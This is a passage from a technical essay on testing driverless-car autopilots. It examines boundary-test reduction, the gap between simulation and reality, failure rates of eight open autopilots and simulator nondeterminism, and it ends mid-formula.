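The definition works in steps, so it covers restarts only at the end of a control cycle. With a 200-millisecond cycle, a car at 27.5 m/s moves 5.5 m between these points. In their 2024 paper, Bozga and Sifakis describe a car that keeps its deceleration constant for a fixed period at a time. Restarting mid-period would shift the moments at which the braking can change, and the car might stop in a slightly different place.

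A determinate autopilot that crashes at the end of a drive will also crash when restarted from any earlier point of that drive. Some of these crashes are not evidence against the autopilot, because a restart too close to the collision, say one metre before it, makes the test impossible to pass. A drive that ends safely doesn't raise this problem, because the rest of the drive is a safe way to continue from each state along the way, provided the restarted car has the same acceleration as it had then.

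## How many tests remain, and what would passing them establish?

Li and colleagues base a test method on rationality, determinacy and a further assumption about starting speeds. A small grid shows how far the method reduces the number of tests. The grid and the figures calculated from it are illustrations, not results from their paper.

Suppose the ego vehicle can start at 20 distances from the conflict point (1 to 20 m) and at 10 speeds (1 to 10 m/s). The arriving vehicle can start at 50 distances (2 to 100 m in steps of 2 m), and the front vehicle can stand at 30 distances (1 to 30 m). As in the worst case described earlier, the arriving vehicle drives at the speed limit and the front vehicle doesn't move. This gives 20 × 10 × 50 × 30 = 300,000 cases. At 20 seconds each, one machine would need about 69 days to run them all.

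| What the tester runs | Why the tester can leave out the rest | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | – | 300,000 |
| One boundary case for each starting distance and speed | Rationality | 200 |
| Boundary cases that start at 20 m only | Determinacy | 10 |
| Boundary cases that start at 20 m and at 1, 4, 7 or 10 m/s | Consistent behaviour between speeds | 4 |

Four tests take less than a minute and a half.

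### What one boundary test covers

For each starting distance and speed, the tester runs the case at (*x̂*ₐ, *x̂*_f), the smallest distances at which the car can go first under full acceleration. With the constants used earlier, these distances are 39.4 m and 13.1 m for a start from 20 m at 5 m/s. If a rational autopilot goes first successfully there, it also does so whenever both vehicles are further away, which covers 527 of the 1,500 grid cases with this start.

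The pass doesn't cover the other 973 cases. In 570, the arriving vehicle is less than 39.4 m away, so the ego vehicle has to wait. A successful crossing is no evidence that the autopilot will wait when it should, and transition failures happen in this region. The 200 tests therefore need to be supplemented with tests in which the arriving vehicle is a little too close. In the remaining 403 cases, the arriving vehicle leaves enough time, but the front vehicle is too close for full acceleration.

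### Starting only from the greatest distance

The step from 200 tests to 10 works because a drive that starts on the boundary stays on it. For example, a car starts from 20 m at 5 m/s with the arriving vehicle 39.4 m away. Ten metres later, the car is doing 8.1 m/s and the arriving vehicle is 16.4 m away, which is also the value of *x̂*ₐ for a new test starting from 10 m at 8.1 m/s. Every point on the drive is therefore a boundary case. If the car passes, determinacy implies that it would also pass a test started at any of those points, and rationality implies that it would then pass in easier traffic.

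However, the ten drives don't pass through every combination of distance and speed. Even the slowest, which starts at 1 m/s, has reached 6.4 m/s when it is 10 m from the conflict point, so none of the ten covers a car that is 10 m away and doing 3 m/s. Adding more starting speeds at 20 m wouldn't fill this gap, because 106 of the 200 combinations on the grid are too slow to lie on any full-acceleration drive that starts there at 1 m/s or more.

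These slow, close starts are common in traffic, such as when a car has braked for one vehicle and then finds a gap behind that vehicle. To include them, the tester can also start the car at 1 m/s from each of the other 19 distances, which makes 29 tests instead of 10. Every combination on the grid then lies on one of the drives or between two neighbouring drives.

### Dividing the speed range

To cover the combinations between two drives, testers must infer what happens at one speed from what happens at another. Li and colleagues divide the range of starting speeds into intervals and test only the ends of each. They assume that the acceleration and braking functions are monotonic, meaning that a car that starts faster reaches the conflict point at least as early and at least as fast, and a car that brakes from a higher speed is still going at least as fast after any given distance.

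The limits for a start from 20 m then move in opposite directions as the speed rises.

| Starting speed | Least *x*ₐ | Least *x*_f |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 39.4 m | 13.1 m |
| 6.5 m/s | 34.2 m | 15.3 m |
| 8 m/s | 30.0 m | 18.0 m |
| Anywhere from 5 to 8 m/s | 39.4 m | 18.0 m |

A car that starts at 5 m/s needs the most time, so that speed sets the minimum distance to the arriving vehicle. A car that starts at 8 m/s needs the most room to stop, so that speed sets the minimum distance to the front vehicle. Any car that starts between 5 and 8 m/s can go first if both distances are at least those in the last row.

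For most speeds, these bounds are stricter than necessary. At 6.5 m/s, they exceed the true limits by 5.2 m for the arriving vehicle and 2.7 m for the front vehicle. A car could safely go first in the cases between the two sets of limits, but the tests at 5 and 8 m/s don't cover those cases.

Li and colleagues measure this loss with a coverage ratio. On a chart of *x*ₐ against *x*_f, they take the area in which the car could go first from some speed in the range, and calculate what share of it falls within the bounds of at least one interval. For a chart that extends to 100 m for *x*ₐ and 30 m for *x*_f, the example gives these values:

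| Speeds tested | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|
| 5 and 8 m/s | 63% |
| 5, 6.5 and 8 m/s | 82% |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 m/s | 88% |

The ratio is useful for comparing divisions on the same chart, but its absolute value means little. If the chart extended to 100 m on both axes, the ratio for the two tests at 5 and 8 m/s would rise from 63 to 82 per cent, because the extra area consists mostly of easy cases. Some of the covered area also provides little evidence. A car that starts between about 7.6 and 8 m/s can go first without accelerating if the arriving vehicle is 39.4 m away. For those speeds, the bounds include only cases that Li and colleagues call irrelevant.

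### Does success at two speeds imply success between them?

Li and colleagues derive bounds that show only that safe policies exist for speeds between the two tested. In describing the full method, however, they claim that success at two speeds implies success at every speed between them, at each speed's own limits. For 6.5 m/s, this would mean success at 34.2 m and 15.3 m, but the derivation supports only 39.4 m and 18.0 m. Even at these longer distances, the existence of a safe policy doesn't show that the autopilot will follow it.

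Rationality cannot fill this gap, because the criticality order compares only cases with the same starting state. Suppose an autopilot accelerates fully when time is short and gently when it calculates that it has time to spare. The arriving vehicle is 39.4 m away and will take 2.62 seconds. From 5 m/s, the ego vehicle has no time to spare, so it accelerates fully and just gets there first. From 8 m/s, it needs only 2.5 seconds without accelerating. From 6.5 m/s, full acceleration would take 2.28 seconds, so the autopilot accelerates gently at 0.5 m/s², takes 2.78 seconds and crashes. It can pass at both ends of the interval and fail in the middle without violating rationality, because the three starting states are different.

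Determinacy would be enough to cover the untested speeds between 5 and 8 m/s if the car's acceleration depended only on its own position and speed. On a chart of speed against position, two drives could never cross, because the car could continue in only one way from any point. A drive that started at 6.5 m/s would stay between the drives that started at 5 and 8 m/s, so it would arrive early enough and slowly enough. But an autopilot that responds to traffic doesn't meet this condition, so the tester has to add a uniformity hypothesis: if the autopilot goes first successfully from two speeds in the same traffic, it also does so from every speed between them.

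### One boundary, several tests

One boundary test per start is enough only for an autopilot that always accelerates fully. If the autopilot can accelerate more gently, the boundary is the curve described earlier, which needs more than a single test at the corner.

For the start from 20 m at 5 m/s, some steady acceleration between 0 and 2 m/s² works in 272 of the 403 cases that the corner test missed because the front vehicle was too close. To cover these as well as the original 527, the tester needs nine boundary tests, ranging from one with the arriving vehicle at 58 m and the front vehicle at 4 m to one with them at 40 m and 13 m. Li and colleagues advise trying several distances around the estimated corner, which allows for this in practice.

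If each of the 29 starts needed nine tests, the total would be 261, which is far more than four but less than a thousandth of the grid. Even with these repairs and some added tests of waiting, the method would save a great deal of testing if its assumptions were true.

### The premises behind a pass

If all the premises in the table are true and the autopilot goes first successfully in every boundary test, it will also do so in every case that those tests cover. Bernot and colleagues described this kind of conditional conclusion, in which hypotheses and passed tests together imply correctness.

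| Premise | What the tester loses if it is false |
|---|---|
| The autopilot is rational. | A pass no longer counts for easier traffic. |
| The autopilot is determinate. | A pass no longer counts for later points in the same drive. |
| The autopilot behaves consistently between starting speeds. | A pass counts only for the speed at which the test started. |
| The acceleration and braking functions are accurate. | The tests may miss the real boundary, and the coverage ratio is wrong. |
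| The car meets one conflict at a time. | Safe behaviour in each conflict no longer adds up to a safe journey. |
| The car perceives its surroundings correctly. | The car may hit a vehicle it has not detected, in a case it would otherwise pass. |
| Conditions are nominal. | The results don't apply to worn brakes, roadworks or drivers who run red lights. |
| The simulator matches reality. | The results apply only to the simulated car. |
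| The software has not changed. | The results apply only to the old version. |

More testing can make up for some false premises. If the autopilot is rational but not determinate, for example, the tester can go back to 200 starts. If the functions are inaccurate, the tester can try more distances. But no number of tests in clear weather will reveal that the car's cameras fail to pick out a grey van in fog.

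Bozga and Sifakis leave perception to a separate module and assume its output is correct. An end-to-end autopilot has no such module, so a tester can't check its decisions separately from its perception.

The last premise can fail before a car leaves the factory. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, includes engineers' accounts of shrinking their neural networks to run in the vehicle, for instance by storing numbers less precisely or removing parts of the network. They then repeated the simulation tests. Rerunning a few boundary tests takes minutes, but the tester also has to establish again that the new version is rational and determinate.

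The argument works only if all nine premises are true. A tester who was 95 per cent sure of each, on independent grounds, would be only 63 per cent sure of them all. A car can be safe even if the argument for its safety fails, so the remaining 37 per cent is not the probability that the car is dangerous.

### How well do simulated results match the road?

Boundary tests are unusually sensitive to simulator errors because both cars reach the conflict point at the same moment. If the real car gets there a tenth of a second later than the simulated one, an arriving vehicle at 15 m/s is 1.5 m further on, and a narrow pass in simulation becomes a crash on the road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a small timing error can change the verdict near a braking threshold. A tester who knows the maximum error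 can allow for it. If it is a tenth of a second, the tester can add 1.5 m to the limit for the arriving vehicle and draw conclusions only beyond that, but the maximum error may not be known.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) directly compares simulated and real tests of a small robot car. The researchers built the car and a simulated copy of it, then ran a modular and an end-to-end autopilot on matching indoor tracks with obstacles. Both autopilots passed every run, simulated and real, when the obstacles stood on straight stretches of the training track, but three harder comparisons had different results.

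| Autopilot and setting | Failures in simulation | Failures on the real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

For the end-to-end autopilot, the simulated result was the opposite of the real one both times. A tester relying on the simulator would have accepted a modular autopilot that failed half its real runs and rejected an end-to-end autopilot that passed all of its real runs.

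The researchers then gave the modular autopilot the exact positions of the obstacles instead of letting it detect them. It passed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real vehicle, so the failures had come from perception. When the researchers fed the autopilots real sensor data with virtual objects added, the number of failures matched the real vehicle's in all three comparisons.

They also found that the braking distance in simulation was 12 per cent too short. With an error of that size, the merging car in the example would need about 15 m to stop instead of 13.1 m, and would hit a front vehicle stopped 14 m ahead. But this measurement is weak evidence, because the difference was 2 cm with a spread of 6 cm, and the simulated car was moving more slowly. The experiment involved few runs, a toy-sized vehicle and no merging traffic, so its failure rates don't carry over to full-size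 cars. It does show that agreement between simulation and the real car on easy cases is no evidence that they will agree on hard ones.

*In the Driver's Seat* reports that engineers drew a similar distinction from experience. They judged whether a simulator was good enough by its purpose, and one that is adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. The premise that the simulator matches reality is therefore more plausible for the decisions of a modular autopilot that receives correct positions than for an end-to-end autopilot that works from simulated camera images.

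The simulated physics can also be badly wrong when a car is near its limits. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares simulated stunt driving with trials on a real vehicle reversing at about 6 m/s. The simulator gave peak sideways accelerations between 3.5 and 11 times the real ones, but only about a tenth of the real body roll. Merging is much gentler, so the errors there are probably smaller. But *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a review of ways to reduce road testing, cautions that minor inaccuracies in a model can significantly change a simulation's outcome.

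The most encouraging results come from *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), by engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA. They paired recordings of real drives with simulations that reconstructed the same scenes, using the same driving software in both. They had 138 pairs at intersections and 75 on winding roads. The correlation between simulation and reality was above 0.9 for the closest distance to another vehicle and for the average distance from the centre of the lane. At intersections, adding simulated data to the 138 real drives let them estimate the average closest distance as precisely as 807 real drives alone would have. But the same team found a correlation of only 0.07 for a four-legged robot's errors in following speed commands, so such a close match can't be assumed.

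A boundary test requires the simulator to give the right verdict in one particular narrow case, and a high correlation with reality does not guarantee that. A simulator that always made the gap between two cars 2 m too wide would correlate perfectly with reality, but it would pass cars that crash on the road. Luo and colleagues also estimate average performance, which they acknowledge may not capture safety-critical concerns.

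Few researchers have measured how often simulated and real test results agree. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies published since 2018 on the gap between simulation and reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 reported safety outcomes of any kind, and only eight reported a rate of passes, failures or human takeovers. The reviewers call for researchers to run matched tests in simulation and in reality and report how often a system passes in one and fails in the other, with separate figures for routine cases and for cases near the boundary between pass and fail.

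## Do existing autopilots satisfy the assumptions?

A few boundary tests are enough only if the autopilot is rational and determinate. In 2025, Li and colleagues checked eight open autopilots for both properties. None was determinate when accelerating, only LGSVL's was determinate when braking, and by their count five were irrational. The team's detailed 2024 results for the modular autopilots suggest that more than five were irrational, and also show that some of the odd behaviour came from the other cars in the tests.

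### How the tests worked

The modular autopilots were Apollo 8.0, Autoware.universe 1.0, and the built-in autopilots of Carla 0.9.15 and LGSVL 2021.3. Li and colleagues ran the first three in the Carla simulator and LGSVL's autopilot in a separate test framework. For the end-to-end autopilots InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, they adapted the Carla Leaderboard's software, where all four already ran.

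Every autopilot was tested in four types of scenario: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing an intersection with yield signs, and crossing one with traffic lights. In the 2024 tests, arriving vehicles had a speed limit of 80 km/h (22.2 m/s). The ego vehicle started merges and yield-sign crossings at 0, 5, 10 or 15 m/s, from the last point where it could still stop. Li and colleagues placed the other two vehicles at distances of up to 320 m, and spaced the tested distances most closely around the point where the autopilot switched from waiting to going first.

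The oracle recorded whether the ego vehicle waited or went first, and whether it did so safely. It checked for collisions and four violations at intersections: sharing the intersection with another vehicle, stopping inside it, entering on red, and still being inside when the cross street got a green light. It also recorded software failures and cases where the ego vehicle stopped halfway and blocked the road.

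The 2025 paper gives most failure rates as percentages, without the number of tests. For the modular autopilots, that number can be found by counting the verdicts published in 2024. Apollo had 1,001 merging tests, Autoware 979 and Carla 1,137, but at traffic lights Apollo had only 61 tests and Autoware 60. Li and colleagues did not make these counts or the others below, but the counts reproduce the 2025 percentages with one exception. The end-to-end autopilots were tested more narrowly. In the scenario types for which the 2025 paper gives the number of starting states, they had two and the modular autopilots had four.

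### What went wrong, and how often

Li and colleagues report four kinds of failure. Two appeared in the discussion of rationality: transition failures, which occur near the switch from waiting to going first, and irrational overcaution. The third, an irrational safety failure, is unsafe behaviour in a case less critical than one the autopilot has passed. The fourth, an overall failure, occurs from a given starting state wherever the other vehicles are, and the car may never go, drive unsafely, or leave its route.

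Transition failures were the most common. The table gives their share of all tests, and a dash means the 2025 paper lists only overall failures.

| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Yield-sign intersection | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 29.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | – | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| Carla | 9.0% | 17.5% | 47.5% | – |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | – |
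| InterFuser | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
| MILE | 9.5% | – | 60.3% | 16.0% |
| Transfuser | 6.8% | – | 71.5% | – |
| LMDrive | 2.5% | – | – | – |

The tests cluster around the switch, where failures are most likely, so these rates do not estimate how often the cars would fail in traffic. For example, Carla's autopilot failed 51 of 263 tests (19 per cent) when merging from a standstill. With the front vehicle at least 20 m away, all its failures occurred when the arriving vehicle started between about 14 and 24 m from the merge point, roughly 3 per cent of the 320 m range. The spacing of the tests also differed between autopilots, so a higher rate does not necessarily mean a worse autopilot.

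A failure does not always mean a crash. Apollo failed 500 of its 903 tests at yield-sign intersections without a collision. It typically drove into the intersection and then slowed down or stopped there to let the arriving vehicle pass. Apollo also failed about 900 of 2,688 lane-change tests, but only 15 of these failures ended in a collision. In the others, either the car got stuck between lanes or the software stopped working, often because it could not find a feasible way to continue.

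Unlike the other percentages, Autoware's 61.2 per cent at yield-sign intersections is probably a pass rate, printed by mistake in the 2025 paper. In the 2024 results, Autoware failed 329 of 849 such tests (38.8 per cent) and passed the other 61.2 per cent.

Autoware's overall failure was that it never changed lanes. While moving, it steers out so gradually that it would hit a stationary vehicle in its own lane even from 54 m behind. It can turn more sharply if it stops first, but its safety rule then requires the arriving vehicle to be at least 3*v* + *v*²/2 away, which is 313 m at the speed limit. A car would need that distance to stop if it took three seconds to react and braked at only 1 m/s². An autopilot this cautious is useless for overtaking, but it isn't irrational.

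MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive did not change lanes, and Carla's autopilot changed lanes only from the two lower starting speeds. At traffic lights, Transfuser never crossed, Carla's autopilot did not cross from two of its four starting states, and LGSVL's autopilot drove unsafely from all four. LMDrive had overall safety failures at both kinds of intersection and sometimes took the wrong route.

The text and results table of the 2025 paper differ in places. In the text, all eight autopilots have transition failures in at least two scenario types, but the table lists them for LMDrive only in merging. The text also leaves LMDrive out of the autopilots that never changed lanes, and reports its safety failure at yield-sign intersections for one of two starting states, while the table lists both. The wrong turns appear only in the text. These discrepancies don't affect the main finding, but the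 figures for LMDrive need particular caution.

### Which failures were irrational?

Li and colleagues found irrational safety failures in all four end-to-end autopilots. The rates were 1.7 per cent in merges and 3.8 per cent in lane changes for InterFuser, 4.2 per cent in merges for Transfuser, 4.9 per cent in merges for LMDrive, and 7.3 per cent at traffic lights for MILE. Among the modular autopilots, they reported such failures only for Apollo, in 3.9 per cent of lane changes.

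For example, Apollo started at 10 m/s with the front vehicle 60 m away in two cases. It changed lanes safely when the arriving vehicle was 70 m behind the merge point, but its software failed during the manoeuvre when that vehicle was 75 m behind. A tester who had assumed rationality would have counted the second case as passed, because the arriving vehicle was farther away.

Li and colleagues treat transition failures as less serious, borderline cases in which an autopilot has to calculate distances and speeds very precisely and overestimates what the car can do. They consider irrational failures more insidious because these can happen where nobody expects them.

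Not every transition failure fits that description. Autoware, waiting at a standstill to merge, crashed when the arriving vehicle started 205 m away, although 60.3 m would have been enough for a safe merge. It waited about nine seconds, then pulled out just as the other car reached the merge point, causing a side collision. Precise arithmetic would not have prevented this crash, which came from bad timing in an easy case.

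A stricter definition would count most of the merging crashes as irrational. The weak form of rationality described earlier requires a car that passes a harder case to pass an easier one too, even if it passed the harder one by waiting. In merges, Autoware always waited safely when the arriving vehicle was 80 m away, and crashed only when it was further away. By this standard, all 176 of its merging failures were irrational, as were all 8 of Apollo's and 93 of Carla's 102.

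Li and colleagues use a narrower rule, under which a failure is irrational only if the autopilot has successfully gone first in a harder case. But some failures they classed as transition failures are irrational even by this rule.

| Autopilot and manoeuvre | Tests | Transition failures | Irrational by the narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, merge | 1,001 | 8 | 8 |
| Autoware, merge | 979 | 176 | 25 |
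| Carla, merge | 1,137 | 102 | 0 |
| Carla, lane change | 1,191 | 209 | 28 |

For example, Autoware approached a merge at 15 m/s with the arriving vehicle 120 m away. It merged safely when the front vehicle was 15 to 45 m beyond the merge point, but when the front vehicle was 50 m or more beyond it, the arriving vehicle hit the ego vehicle. Li and colleagues apparently classed such failures by how close they were to the switch, without checking each one against the passes in harder cases. Applying their rationality rule to every test would add Autoware and Carla to the list of irrational autopilots, making at least seven of the eight, and would weaken their conclusion that this kind of failure is mainly a problem of end-to-end systems.

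### When the other car makes the difference

Many of these failures may have another explanation. The arriving vehicles in the 2024 tests drove under their own autopilots rather than following a fixed script. They could brake or steer in response to what was ahead, so the tester did not fully control how hard a case was.

In a merge, the front vehicle on the main road also blocks the arriving vehicle. A car driven by Autoware needs 60.3 m to stop from the speed limit. If the front vehicle is 45 m beyond the merge point, the arriving vehicle has to start braking about 15 m before the merge point. If it is 80 m beyond, the arriving vehicle can pass the merge point at full speed. Moving the front vehicle farther away gives the ego vehicle more room, but it may also mean that the arriving vehicle is going faster. By Li and colleagues' definition, the second case is then not less critical than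 the first, so a crash there does not prove irrationality.

This objection applies to 57 of the 61 failures in the table's last column, for which the only successes in harder cases had the front vehicle closer. The other four are stronger evidence. With the front vehicle in the same place, between 25 and 40 m beyond the merge point, Autoware merged safely ahead of an arriving vehicle that started 120 m away but was hit by one that started 125 m away. Apollo's software failure with the arriving vehicle at 75 m is also strong evidence, because again only that vehicle's distance had changed.

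The arriving vehicle's behaviour also explains much of Apollo's irrational overcaution, which Li and colleagues found in 12.7 per cent of merges, or about 127 tests. Nearly all of these began at 15 m/s. Apollo usually went first when the arriving vehicle was between 65 and 80 m away, waited when it was between 90 and 150 m away, and went first again from 160 m. The ego vehicle stopped at the edge of the main road in both of the first two ranges. From 90 m or more, the arriving vehicle had time to move sideways within its lane and drive past, but from 80 m or less it did not, so it stopped and let the ego vehicle go.

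Nearly the same behaviour by the ego vehicle therefore counted as progress in one range and caution in the other. The result is still a warning to testers, because a pass at 70 m did not predict the outcome at 100 m. But it comes from two copies of Apollo reacting to each other, and does not show that the copy under test made a bad decision.

Under the 2024 oracle, the vehicle whose front hits the other is at fault, but in 164 of Autoware's 176 merging failures the arriving vehicle ran into the ego vehicle. Counting these against Autoware is reasonable, since it had to give way and often stopped at the merge point or pulled in too slowly. Still, an arriving vehicle with a better autopilot might have avoided some of them. Li and colleagues also let each vehicle drive itself in the end-to-end tests, so those irrationality rates may partly reflect the arriving vehicle's driving.

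### Restarting the car

The evidence against determinacy is clearer, particularly for braking, because a car stopping in front of a fixed obstacle has no other driver to react to. In the 2024 study, Li and colleagues calculated the distance each modular autopilot still needed to stop after slowing from 20 to 15 m/s, and compared it with the distance needed when the car started at 15 m/s.

| Autopilot | Continuing a stop from 20 m/s | Fresh start at 15 m/s |
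|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 20.4 m | 31.7 m |
| Autoware | 23.6 m | 29.8 m |
| Carla | 13.8 m | 15.8 m |

Apollo would crash if a tester restarted it at 15 m/s with 25 m to the obstacle, but it could have stopped with room to spare if it had already been braking. LGSVL's autopilot needed the same distance to stop whether or not it was already braking. In 2025, Li and colleagues reported that the four end-to-end autopilots also failed the braking check, so seven of the eight autopilots failed it.

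The gap grows at higher speeds. At 27.5 m/s, Apollo needed 26.0 m more after a fresh start than when it continued braking from 30 m/s, and Autoware needed 22.1 m more. The acceleration and braking limits published in 2024 imply differences of only about 19 m and 14 m, and the 2025 paper does not explain the discrepancy. Even the smaller differences would be enough to turn a safe stop into a crash.

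Li and colleagues found that none of the eight autopilots was determinate for acceleration. Their example is Carla's autopilot at an intersection with yield signs. The ego vehicle started 11.05 m from the conflict point at 5.0 m/s, with the arriving vehicle 27.6 m away and the front vehicle 12.6 m beyond the conflict point. The autopilot accelerated, crossed ahead of the arriving vehicle and stopped in time behind the front vehicle.

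After 2.7 m, the ego vehicle was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the arriving vehicle was 20.75 m away. Li and colleagues started a new test from the same positions and speeds. This time the autopilot accelerated more gently, and the two cars collided in the intersection. Something that the test case did not include, such as the car's current acceleration, must therefore have affected what the autopilot did.

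One such collision shows that a pass does not automatically cover the rest of the drive, but it does not show how often a restart would change the verdict. Determinacy requires the restarted car to do exactly what it did before, so even a small, harmless difference counts as a failure. The 2025 paper gives no distances for the end-to-end autopilots' braking and no measure of how far the other seven autopilots deviated when accelerating. A tester would need those figures to tell whether the restarts were dangerous or merely different.

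### Changes that should not matter

Some autopilots gave different results when Li and colleagues rotated the scene or added a vehicle that should not matter. Because of the rotation failures, a tester who has checked a junction running north to south can't assume that an identical one running east to west is also safe.

LMDrive's decision to wait once a second car followed the first is harmless by comparison, and a cautious human driver might do the same. But it means that a test result with one arriving vehicle may not hold in heavier traffic, and the reduction to three vehicles depends on such results holding. Li and colleagues give only this one example and don't say whether they repeated it, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

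It also complicates their criticism of the test generator DoppelTest. They counted most of its accidents as repeats because only objects that should not affect the ego vehicle had changed. If an autopilot does respond to such objects, two of these accidents can have different causes, and discarding one as a duplicate may lose information about a fault.

### A comparison with the Carla Leaderboard

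Li and colleagues found large discrepancies between their results for the four end-to-end autopilots and those on the Carla Leaderboard. The Leaderboard uses longer drives that mix ordinary traffic, difficult situations and some situations that no car could handle, and it combines the failures into scores. Its results do not separate accidents the autopilot could have avoided from those it couldn't, and it missed hazards that appeared in the boundary tests.

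A Leaderboard score could indicate how an autopilot performs in everyday driving, but only if the benchmark's mix of situations resembled real traffic, and Li and colleagues point out that the benchmark comes with no explanation of how the two are related. Their own tests are better at finding weaknesses in particular manoeuvres, but they are not designed to represent ordinary traffic, so Transfuser's failure rate of 71.5 per cent in them does not mean that it would fail at seven out of ten real intersections.

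A combined score is also unsuitable for checking rationality. Two autopilots that each fail 5 per cent of tests could receive the same score, even if one fails only the hardest tests and the other fails at random. A few hard tests could stand for many only for the autopilot that fails the hardest ones.

All eight autopilots are open systems, and some drive in ways that no real car could. For example, Carla's autopilot stops from 5 m/s within 0.8 m, an average deceleration of 15.6 m/s², which Li and colleagues call unrealistic. The results therefore do not show whether the autopilots in commercial driverless cars are rational or determinate, and they may not apply to later versions of the same eight. A tester repeating the experiments on a commercial autopilot would have to start it from chosen positions and speeds in a simulator, which normally requires the manufacturer's cooperation.

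## How can the assumptions themselves be checked?

Rationality and determinacy are both claims about pairs of runs. To check rationality, a tester compares a hard case with an easier one. To check determinacy, the tester compares a complete drive with one restarted partway. The tests must first be repeatable, which simulated driving tests often aren't, because neither comparison means much if the same test can end in different ways. Li and colleagues add that coverage also depends on repeatable results, because otherwise the tester can't tell which situations still need testing.

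### Why the same test can end differently

Some variation comes from the controller and some from the platform that runs the test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) studies one system of each kind. The first is a program that sends lifts to waiting passengers. Its search for a good plan is partly random, so it can choose differently each time even though its simulator is deterministic. The second is controlled by a neural network, and most of its variation comes from the platform, including the physics engine, the timing of events and delays in passing messages.

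In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin describe how driving simulators produce such variation. A simulator does several jobs in parallel, such as reading sensors and moving the traffic, and may finish them in a different order each time. Computers also round decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A simulator that schedules events by the real clock instead of simulated time will behave differently on a slower machine. Many simulators, including Carla, run on video game engines, whose designers may prioritize fast graphics over exact repetition.

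Small differences between runs can lead to different outcomes. In one run of a Carla scenario, a car in the next lane overtook the ego vehicle and cut in, causing a severe crash that ended the test. In another run, that car was still behind the ego vehicle when it changed lanes. The collision was milder, and the ego vehicle completed its route.

Osikowicz and colleagues ran 220 Carla scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, an end-to-end autopilot. The results varied in 96 of them, or 43.6 per cent. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, they used a simpler autopilot, and only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied. They counted a scenario as varying if the number of violations changed between runs, even if it failed every time, for example with one collision in some runs and two in others. The share of scenarios that switched between pass and fail may therefore be smaller.

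In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) repeated tests and counted how many both passed and failed. The share ranged from 1 to 74 per cent across five combinations of simulator and autopilot. Transfuser, an end-to-end autopilot, was much less repeatable than Pylot, a modular one.

In 217 of the 220 Carla scenarios, two runs already differed within the first three sensor readings, which suggests that the variation comes from how the simulator sets up the scene. Osikowicz and colleagues also report that the similarity between two runs fell below 10 per cent after 12 seconds. Their measure multiplies together the similarity of every sensor reading and every command, so small differences compound into a low score. At 20 steps per second, an average match of 99.5 per cent would be enough to produce that figure. The verdicts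 are a better guide, although the version of Carla in this study, 0.9.15, has a known fault in its collision detector.

Unrepeatable results can look like irrationality. Suppose an autopilot fails 5 per cent of its runs at random, whatever the distances. It will fail about 5 per cent of the cases that are easier than one it has passed, a rate within the range that Li and colleagues found for irrational failures in end-to-end autopilots. A tester has to run the failed case again to tell random failure from irrationality.

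### Replaying the planner's inputs

In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the variation in Apollo and Autoware. Both planning modules are deterministic, but their input changes from run to run. Other modules send the planner messages about the car's position, the traffic lights and the likely movements of other vehicles, and the planner uses the latest message of each kind. If a message arrives slightly late, the planner uses the previous one and may plan a different path. A different path changes the car's position, which changes the messages that follow.

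In one test, a car was waiting at a red light ahead of Apollo. Apollo stopped behind it in 16 of 20 simulations. In the other four, it pulled up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight, and hit the waiting car.

Huai and colleagues used eight test generators to produce 658 scenarios in which Apollo collided with something, then ran each scenario nine more times. Each round of reruns reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, but only 471 recurred in all nine rounds. The failures to reproduce all came from the other 187 scenarios, roughly a third to a half of which ended without the original collision in any one round.

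DeFT makes these failures repeatable by testing the planner alone.

1. It records the messages that the modules send one another during an ordinary simulation.
2. For each path that the planner produced, it estimates which messages the planner was using. They can't be later than the path itself or older than those behind the previous path, and newer messages are more likely.
3. It feeds these messages to the planner in their original order and compares the new paths with the recorded ones.

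The replay reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 planned paths exactly, while rerunning the whole simulation reproduced 1,116 on average. DeFT recovered the faulty path every time for all 658 collisions. The replay cut the average time to reproduce a failure by 44 to 78 per cent, depending on the test generator. These savings apparently don't count the time spent reconstructing the inputs, which averaged between 13 and 45 seconds per scenario.

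DeFT reproduces only the plan that led to the crash. It takes the positions of the traffic and the ego vehicle from the recording, so the planner's new decisions don't affect what happens next. A tester therefore can't use a recording to check rationality, because if the arriving vehicle started 10 m further away, the ego vehicle might drive differently and the recorded positions would no longer apply. The method also needs a separate planning module, which end-to-end autopilots don't have.

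DeFT could help check determinacy, though. It has to replay the messages in order because the planner keeps some information from one cycle to the next. A tester could start the replay halfway through a drive with a freshly started planner. If its paths differed from the recorded ones, the planner would depend on information from earlier in the drive that isn't in its current inputs. This would be a new use of the method, and it would reveal only the planner's memory, not that of the modules that control the brakes or track other vehicles.

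### What ten passes in a row show

Where replay is impossible, the tester has to repeat the whole simulation. If a test fails with probability *p* each time and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

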